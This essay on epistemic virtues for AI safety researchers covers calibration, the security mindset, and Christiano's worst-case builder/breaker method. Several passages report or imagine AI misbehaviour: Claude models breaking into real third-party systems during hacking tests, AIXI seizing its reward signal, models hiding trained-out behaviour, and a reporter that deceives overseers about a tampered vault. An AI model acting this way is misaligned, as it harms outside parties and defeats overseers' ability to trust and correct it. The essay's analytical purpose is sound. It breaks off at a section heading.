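# Epistemic virtues for AI safety researchers: calibration, foresight and reasoning about worst cases

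## Why researchers on untested risks depend on their own judgement

Epistemic virtues are stable habits of thought, such as checking one's assumptions or admitting how unsure one is, that help a person reach true beliefs. Philosophers have discussed them since Aristotle. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on their own judgement more than most scientists do, because some of the failures that worry them are too dangerous to produce for study. They have therefore taken up the idea of epistemic virtues, but they disagree about which habits make their judgement trustworthy.

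AI safety is the effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found that the simplest account of the field, which includes all and only projects with this aim, is in tension with at least two trends in how safety researchers talk about their work. A large part of the field is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who saw advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned their worry into technical questions, such as how to stop a system from scoring well without doing the task, or how to supervise work that people cannot fully check.

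Some researchers write tests meant to provoke bad behaviour from a model, often by attacking it as a hostile user would. Some study the inner workings of neural networks, and some design controls that would limit the damage if a model misbehaved. Others combine the results into an argument that a given model is safe enough to use.

Car makers crash cars to learn how they fail. Safety researchers can do something similar with small failures, but as Navaie points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they cannot ethically "test to failure" when the failure might be a catastrophe for civilisation. They also have to show that something will not happen, including under conditions nobody has tried, which is harder than showing that a new chess program wins. Suppose a failure occurs with a fixed probability p in each independent trial. The probability of seeing no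 failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 3/p trials. A tester therefore needs about three million trials without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that it happens less than once in a million.

Even that calculation assumes that future cases resemble the trials, which is false if a model recognises a test and behaves well only during the test. Aircraft engineers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, but Navaie notes that they have failure statistics, well-defined failure modes and machines whose behaviour does not drift. Alignment researchers have none of these to the same degree.

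Researchers who study untested risks rely on arguments built from judgements. For example, the AI company Anthropic assessed its own models in its *Risk Report* (2026). One of the report's main claims is that severe and pervasive misalignment which the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely", and it rests on other claims judged "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Working only from the company's internal version of the report, they agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but for a different main reason, which was the limits of what the models could do. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

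Many safety claims may get no independent check. In a pilot study, Navaie read ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim, although nine discussed their own limitations. The sample was small, and only one person coded the papers. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with an independent check runs from zero to 27.8%, so even at the top of that range, most papers would have none.

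### Six assumptions of ordinary science

In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi tried to work out how far this predicament differs from that of other sciences. The phrase "epistemological vigilance" comes from French philosophy of science and sociology, and means always spelling out and questioning the assumptions behind one's notions and experiments. A sociologist without it might ask children to sort their games into three categories the sociologist had invented, then take the results as proof that the categories are real. Shimi lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers commonly rely on and that alignment researchers may not be able to. Most of the doubts about these assumptions come from what Shimi calls strong optimisation, where a system is so good at working things out and acting on them that it can push the world far from its usual course.

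Boundedness is the assumption that the problem has a limit one can estimate. A bridge designer, for example, works out the heaviest load the bridge will carry. Nobody has found a comparable limit on how capable AI systems may become, apart from the very loose ones set by physics. Shimi accepts three responses: solve the problem without a bound, find a real bound, or enforce one. Choosing a bound because it makes a proof work is just wishful thinking.

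Researchers have direct access when they can experiment on the thing they study, as someone who studies fluids can fill a tank with water. Geologists and archaeologists lack it because their subject lies in the past. In 2022 alignment researchers also lacked it, because they had no system of the kind Shimi feared. They now have more to experiment on. The UK government's AI Security Institute set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This is direct observation of a capable system misbehaving, though not of the catastrophe Shimi had in mind.

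Untested risks may also rule out iteration, which assumes that researchers can safely try, fail and try again. Engineers on the Apollo programme saw engines shake, seams evaporate and metal sheets warp, and kept testing until the parts held. The British testers could also learn from failure, and the Institute's cyber tests no longer include internet access as standard. But if a system disabled its overseers, nobody could revise the procedure. Shimi concludes that researchers must either solve the problem before they run such a system or find guarantees that running it is safe. Researchers in the field disagree about whether iteration fails on the most dangerous problems.

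Relaxed ergodicity is the idea that one can estimate what a system will do later by averaging over what it might do now. This works for gas in a box but badly for burglary. How often passers-by happen to lean on an unlocked window is a poor guide to what a burglar will do, because the burglar goes looking for the window. A strong optimiser likewise makes improbable outcomes probable. In listing the limitations of its risk assessment, Anthropic raises the related worry that a model's capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

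Shimi uses "closedness" to mean that a phenomenon can be studied on its own, cut off from the rest of the world. A standard counterexample in computer security is the side-channel attack, where an attacker gets a secret through some detail that the designers left out of their model, such as the power a processor draws. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a plainer, more recent counterexample from AI testing. In four cases, testers told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and the model broke into real systems belonging to other parties. Anthropic's first search, through roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that had also had internet access, including the fourth case.

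The last assumption is that a system responds to intervention in what Shimi calls a "Newtonian" way, moving as expected when pushed, as a trolley does. A tumour may not respond this way, because when a drug blocks some of its signalling pathways, the cancer can adapt through the others. Similarly, developers who train a model out of some bad behaviour might only teach it to hide the behaviour. Shimi admitted that the name fitted poorly and, when a reader asked, explained the assumption as the belief that one can predict the result of an intervention without understanding the mechanism inside the system.

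Doubting one assumption gives researchers reason to doubt others. If there is no limit to what a system can do, there is also no limit to how bad a failed first attempt could be, so iteration looks riskier. If iteration is unsafe, researchers cannot simply wait to study dangerous systems until they arrive.

Shimi gives reasons to doubt the six assumptions but does not prove that any of them fails, and tells readers, "You don't have to accept the issues, just to grapple with them." An appendix gives the stronger view of Conjecture, the organisation where Shimi did the work, that each assumption will break by default. Other fields have had to give up one or another of the six, but Shimi thinks alignment is the only field where all of them are in doubt at once. A sceptic would do best to challenge the premise behind nearly all of these reasons, which is that there will be a very powerful system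 that people cannot interrupt. Anyone who expects AI to improve in small steps, with people able to intervene throughout, has much less reason to give up on iteration or the other assumptions.

### Virtues as abilities and as traits

When experiments cannot settle a question, more depends on the judgement of the person considering it. Philosophers who study good judgement disagree about what an epistemic virtue is. Ernest Sosa, who introduced the notion into contemporary debate in 1980, described one as "a quality bound to help maximize one's surplus of truth over error", a definition that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* explains in detail. By this definition, good eyesight and a reliable memory are virtues. Sosa's fuller version ties each virtue to a particular field of propositions, an environment and a set of conditions. This matters for AI safety because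 someone with reliable judgement about elections may not have it about machines that nobody has built.

Linda Zagzebski and others instead understand epistemic virtues as character traits that a person has to cultivate, such as open-mindedness, carefulness and intellectual courage. Jason Baehr has argued that philosophers who share Sosa's approach should not neglect these traits, because some cases of knowledge cannot be explained without them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* summarises his view, courage and perseverance can help explain how someone came to know something, alongside good perception and memory.

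Safety researchers need both kinds of virtue, abilities and character traits. Skill at assigning probabilities to events is an ability in Sosa's sense, and we can judge it from a forecaster's record without considering their character. The habit of looking for flaws in one's own plan seems more like a trait. Sosa also compares a belief to an archer's shot, which is an achievement only if it hits because the archer is skilled. We can test an archer's skill by asking for more shots. But a researcher who correctly predicts a single event in the history of a technology might have been skilled or lucky, and there may be no similar event to test them on.

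Two popular works introduced many of the people who now work on AI safety to the idea of epistemic virtues. Yudkowsky's essay "Twelve Virtues of Rationality" includes curiosity, relinquishment (letting go of false beliefs), empiricism, precision and scholarship. Its account of humility is the most useful part for a safety researcher, because it requires taking specific steps in advance against one's own errors rather than just admitting that one might be wrong. Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset* contrasts soldiers, who defend a position, with scouts, who want an accurate map even when the news is bad. One of the book's exercises is to ask how credible a piece of evidence would seem if it supported the other side, which a researcher could try after getting a reassuring test result.

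People and institutions link these works to the field. In a *Book Review* of Galef, the blogger Scott Alexander recalled that some members of the online community that formed around 2007 to study bias later went into AI, and that merely learning about biases had not seemed to help people much. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, count web forums and AI forecasting among the main practices that hold the safety community together. Holden Karnofsky warns in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* that too much virtue in a looser sense, such as holding oneself to self-imposed deadlines, can be deadly in work where one cannot tell how progress is going.

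### Calibration and the Brier score

Of all these qualities calibration is the easiest to measure. It is the match between stated confidence and results: of the things to which a calibrated person gives 70%, about 70% happen. A common measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N forecasts:

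Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. If eight out of ten forecasts made at 80% come true, each of the eight adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the two misses adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 0.32 + 1.28 = 1.60, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.16. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Forecasters cannot expect to improve their scores by reporting probabilities they don't believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

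However, calibration alone is not very useful. If it rains in a town on 60 days out of 200, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives the town no more information than an almanac would. This forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. A second forecaster says "90%" on 50 days, 45 of them wet, and "10%" on the other 150, 15 of them wet. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.09. The difference of 0.12 comes entirely from distinguishing wet days from dry ones, which statisticians call resolution. Yudkowsky's virtue of precision is a similar idea. If the true number is 42, "between 1 and 100" and "between 40 and 50" are both correct, but the second is much more useful. A safety researcher who gave every new model the same small chance of a serious incident, based on the past record, might be well calibrated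 and still not help anyone decide which model to hold back.

### How calibration, foresight and worst-case reasoning come apart

A forecaster's score covers only the questions that somebody asked. Foresight is the ability to see a problem before it occurs, including one nobody has asked about. Suppose that before the misconfigured hacking tests, a forecaster had given probabilities for fifty questions about which challenges the Claude model would solve. The forecaster could have been calibrated on all fifty, with excellent resolution, without ever considering whether the simulation was sealed. That was the question that mattered, but missing it would not have worsened the forecaster's Brier score.

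Georgi Gardiner argues in a chapter of Alfano, Klein and de Ridder's *Social Virtue Epistemology* (2022) that someone who pays disproportionate attention to some facts can end up with a distorted picture, even if every fact in it is right. This could happen in Anthropic's risk report, where the company claims that its threat modelling, its account of how harm might come about, is sufficient. If that claim is false, the overall conclusion could be wrong even if the probabilities attached to the listed dangers are all sound.

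People can also have foresight without being well calibrated. Someone who predicts forty disasters, each at 90%, and is right about one may have done a real service by naming it, but nobody should rely on those probabilities. It is hard to tell whether forecasts of catastrophes are well calibrated, because catastrophes are too rare to provide enough outcomes to check the forecasts against.

Worst-case reasoning means treating an unknown part of a problem as if it were as unfavourable as it could be. It need not involve a forecast. An engineer who reasoned this way about the hacking tests would have assumed that the simulation leaked and that the model would find the leak, and might have run the tests on a machine with no network hardware, even while thinking a leak only 2% likely. A Brier score does not apply to this assumption, because the engineer uses it to guide the design and may not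 believe it. Calibration suffers only if the engineer starts to treat the assumption as a prediction. But worst-case reasoning also requires some foresight, because people can assume the worst only about unknowns they have noticed. An engineer who never thought of the network connection would not have made any assumption about it.

Researchers hold four views about which of these abilities the field most needs. Advocates of a security mindset want researchers to routinely ask how someone could make a system fail, and to remove the assumptions its safety depends on. Those who favour worst-case reasoning assume that whatever they do not know about a problem is as bad as it could be, so that a solution does not depend on luck. Supporters of scored forecasting want researchers to state risks as numbers, check those numbers against what happens and revise them. More experimentally minded researchers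 expect most plausible ideas to be wrong, and think that researchers learn fastest to doubt their own ideas by running many quick experiments.

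## The view that safety researchers need a security mindset

The idea of a security mindset comes from computer security. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, described it in *The Security Mindset* (2008). He and a friend once opened a toy ant farm and found a card to send to the manufacturer, who would then mail the ants. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants in the mail, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote on the card. When he learned of a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he noticed that he could paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

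Schneier wrote that good engineers think about how to make things work, while people with a security mindset think about how to make them fail. Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader answered that engineers mostly consider failures that nobody intends, such as lightning striking a power line, whereas security professionals also consider what an intelligent person might do on purpose. The same reader added that accidents are often far more likely than attacks, so it is often better to listen to the engineer.

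Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up Schneier's term in two fictional dialogues in 2017. In the first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security professional called Coral tries to explain to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is so hard to write. Coral divides the security mindset into two skills. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks, including strange ones, and blocking each of them. The rarer skill, which Amber names "deep security", means starting from the argument that the system is safe and trying to make it depend on as few assumptions as possible, because any of them might be false.

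### Protecting a password file

Coral's main example is a computer that keeps a file of its users' passwords to check logins. An ordinary paranoid worries that an attacker will read the file, and hides it in a protected part of the disk. The system is now safe only if nobody can read that part of the disk. Coral dislikes this assumption because the code that protects it may contain bugs, and there may be a way to read the disk without going through that code.

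Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so it must store the key somewhere, and an attacker may steal the key too. Amber would hide the key in a different place from the file, so the attacker has to steal both. Coral asks why she wouldn't use seven keys in seven places.

An attacker who has found two of the seven keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk, so the chances of finding each key are not independent. If they were independent and each 10%, the chance of finding all seven would be 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. But if there is a 1% chance of a bug that exposes the whole disk, the risk is at least 1%, however many keys the programmer adds. Each hiding place also needs more code, which might contain such a bug.

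Coral's solution is to avoid storing the passwords. The computer instead stores a hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and checks whether the result matches the stored hash. An attacker who steals the file gets only the hashes, which do not work as passwords.

Some users choose weak passwords, and attackers have tables of the hashes of common ones. The computer therefore adds a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an entry on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives the example of the password "rainbow" and the salt "Q4bL". An attacker may well have the hash of "rainbow", but not of "Q4bLrainbow". Coral would still make the password file hard for attackers to read, in case somebody has secretly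 broken the hash function.

To practise deep security, Coral suggests writing the argument for a system's safety as a list of factual statements that begin "I believe". The statements should avoid words like "enough" and "too hard", which assume the result one hopes for. Amber's first attempt, that the login system works to keep out attackers, assumes success. Coral offers "nobody can guess the password" as a rough draft, but this still only predicts that the attacker will fail. She would replace it with the beliefs that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. Fifty bits of entropy means roughly that an attacker has 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 quadrillion) equally likely passwords to try, so if both beliefs are true, the attacker's chance of success is at most about one in 1,100. The trillion-guess limit depends on three further beliefs: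 that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, that the attack lasts less than a month, and that the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together, these limit the attacker to about 780 billion guesses.

Writing the beliefs down also shows that the limit of one attempt per second applies only to people who are trying to log in. A thief with a copy of the hashes could test guesses on other machines as fast as those machines could run. Hashing makes it much less important to keep the file secret, but the system's security still partly depends on it.

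### The logistic success curve

In the second dialogue, Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Amber has invested in a company building drones to fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Its head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security once a prototype works. When Amber worries that somebody might fool the drones into giving out money, he answers that of course the company will not program them to give money to just anyone. Amber asks Coral to offer him a few tips, reasoning that raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

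Coral replies that chances of success often follow a logistic curve, on which an improvement multiplies the odds and does not add a fixed number of percentage points. If x is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, the probability of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This curve is nearly flat close to 0% and 100%, and steep in the middle. Suppose Coral's advice would make Topaz's odds of success five times better. If the odds against him are 1,000,000 to 1, they improve to 200,000 to 1, and his chance of success rises from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. If his chance had been 15%, the same advice would have raised it to about 47%, a gain about 80,000 times as large in percentage points.

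Coral concludes that a company like this needs a founder or cofounder with the full security mindset, because an outside adviser would have to win an argument over every inconvenient measure and would soon run out of influence. By the same reasoning, an AI developer far below the necessary standard would gain almost nothing from a few extra precautions. Yudkowsky came to think that humanity was in roughly this position. In April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's Day joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

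The arithmetic is correct, but somebody has to judge where a project stands on the curve, and Coral does so without having met Topaz. One reader of the second dialogue asked whether Coral could make a million predictions like this one and be wrong only once. Even slight doubt about Coral's judgement makes the advice much more valuable. If there is a 1% chance that the company really has a 15% chance of success, the advice adds about 0.3 percentage points to the overall chance of success, some 800 times the increase that Coral's own odds imply.

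The same reader offered PayPal as a counterexample. It succeeded largely because it was good at fighting fraud, although its founders had not expected fraud to be a problem. But PayPal could lose some money to criminals, learn from the losses and carry on. Yudkowsky thinks the developers of very capable AI will not have this chance.

### Why Yudkowsky applies this to AI

On this view, security is relevant to AI even when nobody is attacking the system. Coral tells Amber that the adversary matters less than the optimisation, by which she means any process that strongly selects for particular outcomes. If a program accepts one kilobyte of input, it can receive about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input has a one in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of doing so. Even at a billion random inputs per second, the program would almost certainly not misbehave before the end of the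 universe. But somebody who understands the program may be able to work out one of the bad inputs. Adam Shimi makes the same point with a burglar who looks for the unlocked window.

A capable AI system that searches for ways to achieve its goal might find flaws that ordinary testing would almost never reveal. Arbital's central example is AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the agent's creators would train it to do what they wanted by controlling the signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. The agent would then be working as designed, since its only goal is to maximise the signal.

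Yudkowsky wants developers to remove the assumptions that such a search could exploit. He once discussed measuring how fast an AI system was improving itself, in case it made a breakthrough overnight with nobody watching. The other person doubted that a system would improve so fast. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess, and that the system should pause after a set amount of improvement until a programmer approves it. This is safe whether the improvement takes a year or a millisecond, provided that the pause works.

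Yudkowsky also believes that the first critical attempt has to succeed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, using "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). They say developers can test their ideas only before an AI could kill everyone, but the ideas must work "on the first try" once it can, in a passage Adler quotes in a review of the book. The book's online supplement compares this to testing whether your co-worker Bob would make a good dictator by making him the mock dictator of your town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up.

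Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher, disputed this comparison in the discussion of *A Non-Review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He expects many generations of Bobs, who start as interns and gradually take on more responsibility. For the test to be uninformative, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak therefore expects increasingly large failures along the way. If the outcome is disaster, he thinks it will be because people "had many shots and missed them all". Another participant replied that developers could fix every failure they saw and still not know whether their fixes would hold once an AI could actually take over.

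Barak's argument is a good reason to expect warnings, especially as AI systems already misbehave in ways that their developers can study. But there is still a last untested step, and its danger depends largely on whether AI systems that would betray people later also tend to show signs of this earlier.

### The habits this view recommends

Researchers who accept this view try to state every assumption a safety plan depends on. If a critic gives a reason why the plan will fail and the researcher answers that it will still work because of two other facts, Arbital advises marking those facts as "load-bearing" so that everyone remembers to check them.

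Researchers with a security mindset presume that each of their new plans is flawed, and they attack it before anyone else does. This is hard because people are reluctant to look for problems in their own ideas. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that an AI that wanted to compress its sensory data better would do science and create art. It could do far better by setting up sources of encrypted zeros and then revealing the key, which would make a long stream of apparent noise trivial to compress. To train people to notice such flaws, MIRI used to ask new researchers to write a simple program that would either do something useful or destroy the world if run on an imaginary computer with unlimited power. Senior researchers then argued about what the program would really do.

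A plan that works only if a convenient assumption is true deserves particular distrust. Late in the second dialogue, Amber proposes to assume that Coral is wrong, because otherwise Amber cannot win. Coral can imagine somebody doing this once in a lifetime, but warns that such assumptions quickly build up. A plan that needs five independent assumptions to be true, each with a 20% chance, will work about once in 3,000 tries.

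Finally, people with a security mindset take an interest in failures that seem harmless. The computer scientist Ed Felten gave an example in Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*. Companies that did not want replies to their emails used a false return address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive their misdirected mail, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A clever programmer might have foreseen this, but Coral would prefer a system that is safe even if nobody foresees it, for example because it never sends a reply to an address the company does not control.

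### Does machine learning resemble computer security?

In 2023 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, objected that intuitions from computer security do not predict how machine learning behaves. Most fields are not like computer security, and machine learning has its own oddities. For example, researchers can often swap components of a neural network without changing much about what it does, whereas a rocket would fail if engineers swapped its parts.

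Pope mainly argues that nobody is trying to defeat the researchers during training. Attackers will adapt to a computer defence that blocks 99% of new attacks until it blocks almost none, but the training process will not adapt to defeat a method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time. Users try to trick finished chatbots into misbehaving, but Pope sees no sign that the chatbots are trying to trick themselves.

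He also gave an example of Yudkowsky's intuitions being wrong. Yudkowsky had assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for training AI to produce images, were too finicky to have worked on the first try, but their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said they worked in less than a day. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the expectation that complicated new ideas in machine learning will fail at first.

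One reader replied to Pope that intelligence is the whole point of artificial intelligence, so researchers must ask what happens when the AI itself thinks about their safety measures. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and that a security mindset would then be appropriate, but he denied that the training process is an adversary. They still disagreed about how easily training produces a misaligned AI, which experience with hackers cannot settle.

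According to a critical comment on Arbital's entry, it is reasonable to assume that a system built to maximise something may do it extremely well, as AIXI would. It is much more speculative to assume that training a system to do something impressive may produce a malicious superintelligence with some other goal. The comparison with computer security supports the first assumption, but the second needs evidence from machine learning.

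Pope's objection therefore works well against using the security mindset to predict that alignment will be hard. It works less well against using the mindset to design safeguards for a model that might already be misaligned, because Pope accepts that such a model would be an adversary. The presence of an adversary is also only one of the reasons for assuming the worst that the researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes, and deep security can help without one. For example, an accidental misconfiguration connected Anthropic's hacking tests to the open internet. The testers were relying on a false assumption, and writing down their assumptions might have led them to check it.

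### Forgotten false alarms

*The Psychology of Security (Part 2)* (Schneier, 2008) discusses the "availability heuristic", by which people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. This is a problem for the security mindset because the story of donotreply.com is easy to remember, while nobody tells stories about strange bugs that did no harm. If attackers exploit five out of a thousand far-fetched flaws, security professionals may be able to describe all five and still greatly overestimate the danger of the next such flaw.

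A reader of the second dialogue who had worked in fraud prevention raised a related doubt. Companies lose a little to fraud each year and take cheap precautions, but not the elaborate ones security experts would like. If the experts were right, the reader wrote, the world financial system should be about to collapse. Perhaps the companies are sensible to take only the cheap precautions.

Coral agrees that many companies can fix bugs as they show up, if their products do not handle money or valuable data and could not injure anyone. The case for stricter habits depends on how much damage a failure would do. If only 0.5% of flaws lead to a disaster, but each disaster costs a thousand times as much as fixing a flaw, then fixing every flaw costs a fifth of the expected loss. Memory may also mislead in the other direction, since people do not tell stories about flaws that were fixed in time either.

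This reply justifies precautions but doesn't show that the alarms are accurate. Schneier himself later criticised worst-case thinking. Precautions also take time that researchers could spend on other work. The critical commenter on Arbital's entry points out that some safety proposals would make AI systems a hundred times as expensive to run, so developers probably wouldn't adopt those proposals, however secure they were. The commenter would look for workable methods before attacking them with a full security mindset, and guesses that this would also have been the right order in the early days of cryptography.

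### Who has the mindset?

Yudkowsky wants people with a security mindset to lead dangerous projects, which requires some way to find them. Coral, a character in his dialogue on the subject, believes that the mindset is distinct from general intelligence and programming ability, and that many people may never learn it. Her evidence is the poor state of security on the internet, including websites whose password rules favor "Password1!" over a string of four random words. This shows that good security is rare, but the reason may be that companies aren't paying for it. One defender of the dialogue conceded that Yudkowsky had given little evidence that the skill is often untrainable.

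Others think people can learn the security mindset. The programmer Colin Percival replied to Schneier in *Security is Mathematics* (2008) that universities had successfully taught it for centuries. Schneier suspected that it was hard to teach, but he was interested in a University of Washington course where Tadayoshi Kohno encouraged students to write security reviews of everyday things. One student noticed that she had collected her car from a dealership just by giving her last name, but nobody measured whether the course had changed how she thought.

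Coral's account also makes her claims hard to check. She says people with the mindset can tell who lacks it, but ordinary paranoids may not be able to tell who has it. When Amber asks how Coral knows she is not overrating herself, Coral offers no test and instead warns against too much modesty. A reader's story suggests outsiders can do better than she fears. A medical equipment company sent a manager to training courses and hacker conferences, and after some years he could judge consultants' work and hire good security staff.

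Schneier's demand that experts show what they have broken is the best answer to the problem of measurement. Someone who has found real flaws in other people's codes has demonstrated a skill, wherever it came from. Arbital adopts the demand and asks AI safety experts for a similar record, preferably in a domain where they can prove that the flaws exist.

Pope doubts that this works for alignment, because researchers often disagree about whether somebody has broken a proposal. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested building AI systems that find it rewarding when people's faces and voices show happiness. Yudkowsky objected that such a system might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope also doubts that Hibbard's scheme would work, but thinks Yudkowsky's objection relies on hard-to-test beliefs about how training shapes an AI's goals. Whether someone counts the objection as a success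 or a false alarm will depend on whether they share those beliefs. A fairer test would be to plant known flaws in some safety plans, leave others sound, and count the flaws each researcher finds and the sound plans they reject.

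## Worst-case assumptions as a way of solving problems

A cryptographer designing a way to send private messages assumes that a spy reads every one, even though the cryptographer knows that usually nobody does. The assumption is simple, and a method that works against a spy who sees everything will also work against one who sees less. Some AI safety researchers assume the worst for the same reason, though they may expect things to go much better. This overlaps with the security mindset, but a researcher can do it without expecting an attack.

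### Christiano's method

Paul Christiano, who worked on language model alignment at OpenAI before he founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), described his version of this approach in *My research methodology* (2021). He wanted to prevent "egregious misalignment", where an AI system strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most ways of preventing this depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. He looked for a training method that would work whatever those facts turned out to be. He would accept a method only if he could not tell any plausible story in which it led to egregious misalignment. It also had to be competitive with ordinary training, since developers might not use a method that cost far more.

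In practice he alternates between thinking of a training method and a story about how it fails. The story can be unlikely, but it must not contradict anything he knows about the world. This can make the worst case easier to work on than the realistic case, because he needs only one story to reject a method and doesn't have to wait for an experiment. He can also use very simple imaginary cases, because a method that is supposed to work in every case has to work in those too.

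A failure story can turn out to describe something impossible. Christiano once imagined an AI that predicted human behaviour by simulating the atoms people are made of, so that nobody could connect its model to the things they cared about. He then noticed that this couldn't happen, because the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. But the problem remained, since an AI that used a simpler but equally alien model would cause the same trouble.

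If every method he can think of fails, he looks harder for contradictions in the stories, and he may add an assumption about the world that rules some of them out. Otherwise he tries to combine the stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible, which he would also count as a success.

In 2021 Christiano thought there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could construct a failure story on paper. He did not think such a strategy would be enough, and he expected applied work to end up far larger than the theory. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming. When a reader asked how his standard compared with ordinary paranoia and the security mindset, in Yudkowsky's sense of those terms, Christiano saw little difference between his standard and ordinary paranoia. He would wait until people had spent a long time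 failing to find a failure story before trying to argue that none could exist.

### One round of builder and breaker

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) presented the method as a game. A builder proposes a way to train an AI, and a breaker describes a possible world in which the proposal fails.

Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences, which are too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. But footage can also look good when someone has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the swap or tampering would happen. Christiano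 and his co-authors therefore want to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor has worked out, such as whether the diamond is still there.

The builder first suggests training the reporter on easy cases, where people can be sure of the right answer. For example, they could let a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering would be obvious. The builder hopes that the reporter will then answer honestly in harder cases.

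The breaker responds by describing a possible world in which the predictor makes its predictions with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by arrows that show which variables depend on which others. The people who judge the footage also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs has a variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's has a variable for what is at each point in space.

In this world, the builder wants the reporter to translate between the two nets. The reporter would search the predictor's points in space until it found the diamond, then report whether the diamond was in the vault or in a robber's bag. This reporter is called the direct translator.

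The breaker then describes a bad reporter, the human simulator, that training might produce instead. It works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted footage and gives that as its answer. In the easy cases people are always right, so both reporters give the same answers and fit the training data equally well. But when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

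The builder can still win by finding a contradiction in the breaker's story. Real neural networks are messier than Bayes nets, but this doesn't contradict the story, because a network could reason like a Bayes net at least some of the time, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sees no reason why a messier network would be easier to make honest. The builder has no argument that training would favour the direct translator, so the breaker wins.

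In the next round, the builder asks a trusted person to operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. This person knows what happened and can supply the correct answers, so a reporter that imitates the watchers will make mistakes in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. It would catch every trick that the operator could think of, but would miss an attack based on physics that people do not know. Several more rounds produced no method that survived. Christiano still gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution existed.

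The breaker has to show a clear failure, in which the AI understands a question, knows the right answer and gives an unambiguously wrong one. The breaker does not have to show that this failure is likely, so a win for the breaker shows only that the builder's method might fail, not how often it would.

### Six reasons to assume the worst

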